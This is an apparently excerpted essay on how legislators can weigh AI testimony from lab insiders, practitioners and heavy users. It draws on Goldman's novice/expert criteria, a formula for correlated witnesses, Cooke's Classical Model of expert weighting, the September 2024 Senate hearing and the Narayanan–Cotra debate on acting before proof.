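Novices can rarely check the technical steps in an expert's argument. Goldman suggests watching the debate instead. If one expert keeps answering objections and the other never does, the first probably knows more, although a fluent speaker may only have had more practice. Lab staff are hard to judge this way because they can end an argument by saying that the evidence is confidential. The evidence may be confidential, but a listener shouldn't count saying so as an answer. A practitioner can often turn a technical dispute into one that anybody can follow. For example, a lawyer can show a committee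 that a case cited by a model doesn't exist. A heavy user can sometimes repeat a request in front of the committee.

Credentials are most useful for weighing practitioners' testimony, but a medical licence certifies knowledge of medicine, not AI. An insider's job title shows which team they work on, and therefore what they have probably seen. Heavy users seldom have credentials, but their skill can be tested, as researchers did with the frequent ChatGPT users who could spot AI-written articles without having any credentials for it.

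On interests, Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to be cautious when someone who owns shares in an AI company praises its next model. It doesn't prove that money distorted the results, since companies may have paid to study more promising drugs. Practitioners may fear for their jobs or sell AI consulting, and some heavy users sell newsletters. Goldman is more worried about a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts a novice might consult would have it too.

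Track records may be the best evidence of the five. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Anyone can check a forecast about AI in the same way if it has a date and a clear outcome. Most witnesses have never made such forecasts, though some have made public claims that a committee could look up. For example, anyone impressed by Matt Shumer's essay in 2026 could have checked what had happened to his claims for Reflection 70B.

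Although the philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up this approach, policymakers have options that Goldman's novice lacks. A juror can't research an expert witness's record, as Goldman points out, but a legislature can pay for a test, demand documents or call the same witness back in a year.

### Whose word counts for which claim

A witness can be reliable about one kind of claim and no better than a stranger about another.

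| Kind of claim | Insider | Practitioner | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model does now on a given task | Counts most for unreleased models the person has used. Needs the test conditions, because outsiders can't repeat the test | Counts most for whether work in their own field is correct. Needs measurement for time saved, which people misjudge | Counts for recurring faults and sudden changes. Needs an expert to check specialist answers |
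| What it could do with better elicitation | Counts most, because staff see large budgets and further training. Needs figures, because "it could do more" is hard to refute | Counts for what expert instructions and professional tools add. A failure doesn't show that the model can't do the task | Counts if others can repeat the success. A trick that worked once needs a proper test |
| What the next models will do | Counts most for the next few months, if the person has seen early results. Needs outside forecasts beyond that, because staff may share the same optimism | Adds little, because practitioners see only past releases | Adds little, for the same reason |
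| What effect this has on work and society | Counts for changes inside the company. Needs data from elsewhere, because AI companies are unusual workplaces | Counts most for changes in their own job and workplace. Needs surveys to show whether other workplaces are similar | Counts only for personal habits. Needs surveys for anything wider |

Many claims that matter to policymakers have parts that different groups know about. "This model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus" is partly a claim about elicitation, or what the model can be made to do, and lab staff can say how a version without safety filters performed. A biologist has to judge whether the instructions would work. Neither can say whether an amateur could follow them, so someone would have to test that with amateurs and a harmless substitute for the virus. A committee that divides the claim this way can ask each witness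 only about the part they know.

### Why ten colleagues aren't ten witnesses

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers, however many there are. The same can be true when followers sometimes disagree with the guru. If a second witness is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, their agreement adds no evidence for the claim, even if the two agree only 40% of the time.

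Colleagues at a lab are rarely that extreme. They have some evidence of their own, but also read the same memos and see the same charts. A standard formula estimates how many independent witnesses they are worth:

Effective number of witnesses = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of witnesses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they go wrong independently and 1 if they always go wrong together. The formula comes from statistics, where it gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be as precise as the average of n correlated ones.

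Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's next model will be a large advance. Ten employees say that it will be, and each statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the statements were independent, the senator would multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5^10, or about 58, and the probability would rise to 94%. If the correlation between any two statements (ρ) is 0.5, the ten employees count as only 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent witnesses. The senator should then multiply the odds by about 2.1, which raises the probability to 34%.

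Ten more colleagues would raise the probability only from 34% to 35%, while one equally reliable witness whose errors were independent of theirs would instead raise it to 44%. Even a thousand employees would count for slightly less than two independent witnesses, and three independent sceptics would outweigh all ten employees.

The formula is exact for the average of measurements, so applying it to likelihood ratios for yes-or-no statements is an approximation. The answer also depends heavily on ρ, which the senator would have to guess. If ρ were 0.1, the ten employees would count as about 5.3 independent witnesses, and the probability would be 68%.

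A committee can at least ask how each witness reached their opinion. Goldman argues that a second opinion adds something if the person giving it could have noticed a mistake that the first person missed. An employee who ran a separate test of the model or looked for errors in a colleague's result could have noticed one, but an employee who only read the summary couldn't. The same question applies to practitioners who all took advice from one AI model, or to heavy users who learned about a fault from the same forum.

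### Testing the experts

A committee could also measure reliability directly. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the Classical Model, a method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions. Researchers have since used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Each expert answers the questions the organisers want answered, along with test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers have or will soon get but the experts don't know. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The true value should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time.

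The organisers then calculate two scores from the test questions. The first measures whether the true values fall inside and outside the expert's ranges as often as they should. For example, if 7 of 10 true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because that would happen to an accurate expert only about once in 110,000 times. An expert could avoid this by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the second score rewards narrow ones. The organisers base each expert's weight on the product of the two scores, and give no weight to experts whose first score falls below a threshold.

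In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts answered a test question about how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200, but the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533. When the researchers combined the experts' full ranges instead, the middle of the result was close to 200, whether or not they gave some experts more weight.

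In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally, across 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated the performance weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and scored them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If neither method were better, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in five million tries.

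The experts also differed more than luck can explain. About three quarters of them failed a standard statistical check of their accuracy. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel had a higher average accuracy than 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone should have produced two or three.

Most of the improvement in single best estimates came from asking for ranges. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining their ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as weighting those ranges by the experts' performance. A committee that lacks time to test its witnesses could therefore get much of the benefit by asking each for a range.

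### Objections to Cooke's method

Cooke co-wrote both main reviews of the evidence, and other researchers have been less impressed. Colson and Cooke (2017) recount the dispute in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

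Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester leaves out one of the tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times as much weight as the other, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

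In their own analysis, however, the weighted forecasts were somewhat less accurate than the equally weighted ones on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. True values fell outside the weighted forecasts' ranges too often. The weighted forecasts still performed better overall because their ranges were much narrower. A policymaker who mainly fears nasty surprises might prefer the wider ranges of the equally weighted forecasts.

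Weights can also be unstable when there are few test questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one case when different sets of three questions were left out. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of it, depending on which questions were omitted. The method also takes time and needs analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain them to officials. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

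### What a version for AI witnesses would need

AI suits this method in one respect, because many questions about it have answers within months. Organisers could ask lab staff, practitioners, heavy users and professional forecasters what a named benchmark's top score will be in March, how much time AI will save in a planned company trial, or what share of AI-written changes a software project will accept. The 33 studies Colson and Cooke reviewed each used 7 to 17 test questions, and it would be sensible to use more for AI.

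The test questions would have to resemble the questions policymakers need answered. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be bad at predicting layoffs, so each of the four kinds of claim would need its own questions and weights. No set of test questions could show who is right about 2040, because people who forecast well over the short term may not do so over the long term.

A lab employee who has already seen the next model's score can give a very narrow range and be right, which shows access rather than judgement. The organisers may welcome that if they want to know about the next model, but it would give the employee too much weight on questions where access doesn't help. The organisers could ask people to mark the answers they already know, and then score those answers separately. They should also exclude questions whose outcome a witness can influence, such as the release date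 of the employer's next model.

Companies would have to let staff take part, perhaps under code names, without punishing them for unwelcome answers. The test would also give organisers an estimate of ρ, which they now lack, by showing how often colleagues make the same mistakes. They could then use that estimate, rather than a guess, to decide how much weight to give colleagues' agreement.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

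On September 17, 2024, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris testified to a US Senate subcommittee (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). All four had worked in or overseen AI companies, but none then worked for a company building frontier models. Senator Josh Hawley contrasted them with the executives who had testified earlier, who he said "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying.

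| Witness | Experience inside companies | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | On OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 | No date of her own, but said many people in the labs expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and some in 1 to 3 | The one-year estimate was wrong, and the others are pending |
| Saunders | On OpenAI's technical staff for three years, until February 2024 | AGI is plausible in as little as three years, and there is at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about three | Pending until about September 2027 |
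| Mitchell | Researcher at Microsoft and Google | None, and doubted that "human-level" AI was a clear idea | Nothing to score |
| Harris | At Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023 | Realistic video fakes, live audio fakes that talk to millions of people, personalised election calls, and automated sex schemes aimed at children | Realistic AI video is now common. The rest had no dates or quantities |

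Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, knew a great deal about what people in the industry believed. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) reports other people's short timelines for AGI and states plainly that Toner didn't know how long there was to prepare. A senator who concluded that Toner had predicted AGI within three years would have mistaken a report of opinions for a forecast.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". By that definition, AGI hasn't arrived, despite the proofs of 2026. The 10% figure comes from an answer at the end of the hearing, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024). It will be hard to score, partly because "at least 10%" covers everything from 10% to certainty. People will also disagree about what "could be" catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic considered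 Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release in April 2026, and someone could argue that it already qualifies.

Saunders added that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar risks. The formula discounts this kind of agreement because these people worked together. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months earlier, and the main new evidence in the testimony was OpenAI's public announcement of o1. According to Saunders, o1 had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. A senator could usefully have asked how many attempts o1 was allowed.

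The most valuable part of Saunders's testimony was his claim that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Unlike a forecast, this was a specific claim about something he had been able to observe, and investigators could have checked it against the company's records. No practitioner or heavy user could have given them this information.

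The four witnesses worried about different things but largely agreed on what to do. Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all called for protection for whistleblowers and more outside scrutiny of models. Harris, who works on election fakes and biased algorithms, described attending conferences with researchers who feared human extinction and finding almost no disagreement with them about policy. This agreement is worth more than agreement among colleagues about a date because it came from people with different fears. But all four were critics of the industry, and the subcommittee had chosen them.

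### Whether to wait for proof

Insiders disagree, so a government that defers to them must still decide which ones to trust, even though a few months' warning from them may be worth a lot. Sam Altman had assured the same subcommittee that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before releasing them, but Saunders, who had worked there, testified that it put speed ahead of rigour. When Hawley read Altman's assurance aloud, Toner said it could be accurate, but that the question was how much testing was enough.

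Policymakers are right to heavily discount insiders' vague forecasts when a company would make them in any case. Some people would discount all insider testimony this way, because of insiders' incentives and because so much of the evidence is public. That would be a mistake for statements that are specific, checkable or against the speaker's interests, such as Saunders's account of OpenAI's security.

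In a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues for acting on measured evidence. He says that people who want governments to intervene should name an observable sign that would show the danger is growing. Without one, he thinks, their argument has the same structure as a call for expensive preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. He also warns that governments would rapidly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom to prevent speculative risks. Opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill, had already united powerful companies with scholars who objected on principle.

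Narayanan said he would change his mind if, for example, there were evidence that better AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders. He wanted regular contests between automated attack and defence, like one that the US defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016. A single impressive hacking model, such as Mythos Preview, wouldn't settle whether attackers benefit more, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and fix them.

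Cotra replied that the measurement may come too late. She imagined a trial in 2027 showing that AI can guide random high school students through making smallpox. Governments would then wish they had restricted the most capable open models in 2025, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan accepted that strong enough evidence of this kind could justify some form of pause, if a pause would keep the ability from attackers. He hoped that regular testing would reveal the danger long before that point.

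Toner gives another reason not to wait for scientific agreement. AI companies often argue that the science is too immature for regulation, yet they keep building and selling more capable systems. Waiting therefore leaves the companies to decide in the meantime. This argument supports doing something, but it doesn't show which measures are worthwhile.

More expensive measures should require stronger evidence. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent harm worth L if a claim is true. It is worth taking when the probability of the claim is greater than C / L. If the harm would be $1 billion, a reporting rule that prevents it for $10 million is worthwhile when the probability is above 1%, while a delay that costs $600 million needs a probability above 60%. In the earlier example, ten colleagues with correlated errors raised the probability to 34%, which would justify the reporting rule but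 not the delay. A senator who treated the colleagues as independent would put the probability at 94% and wrongly approve the delay as well. Real harms are much harder to price, and this calculation leaves out Narayanan's concern about legitimacy.

Cotra proposed requiring companies to reveal how they use AI internally, including results from productivity trials and whether AI systems manage teams or move large amounts of money. This would be fairly easy, and Narayanan strongly supported it, saying such evidence could substantially change his views. METR's later study of Anthropic provided some of this evidence, but only for one company and with many redactions.

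Governments can also decide in advance what they will do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. Toner calls such arrangements "if-then commitments" and notes that companies have adopted voluntary versions. A law might require stronger security as soon as an outside test shows that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. Lawmakers could agree on such a law even if they disagreed about when a model would reach that point. The law would work only if testers got early access and tried hard enough to bring out the ability. Toner also describes the science of measuring AI risks as extremely immature.

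An insider's credible and specific warning should be enough for policymakers to start an investigation, require documents or pay for a test. It should rarely justify an expensive restriction by itself, unless waiting for the test would make the harm impossible to prevent.

### Questions for each kind of witness

A committee can learn a lot from an insider by asking:

- Have you used this model yourself, have you seen its results, or did colleagues tell you about it? When did you last have access?
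- How many attempts and how much computing did the model need? What did it fail at in the same tests?
- Which document, or which person outside your team, could confirm this?
- Do you own shares in the company or a competitor, and has anyone asked you to sign an agreement that limits what you can say?
- What did you predict a year ago, and what did you expect before you joined?

A practitioner's answers depend more on the work they have checked:

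- Which model did you use, in which month, and with which tools?
- Can you show us an output, explain what is right or wrong with it, and say how long it took you to find out?
- Did you write down your own view before you saw the model's?
- If AI saves you time, how did you measure that, and which tasks did you leave out?
- Which parts of your job have you never asked it to do?

With a heavy user, the committee needs to find out what the person could actually see:

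- Which version and subscription do you use, and have you tried the strongest model available?
- Can you make the success or failure happen again, and how often does it happen?
- Who checked the answers that you couldn't check yourself?
- When did the problem start, and does it also occur outside the app you normally use?
- What do you use AI for most, and what have you hardly tried?

Any witness who makes a prediction should have to give a date, a probability and a result that would prove it wrong. The committee can then publish the prediction and invite the witness back when that date arrives.
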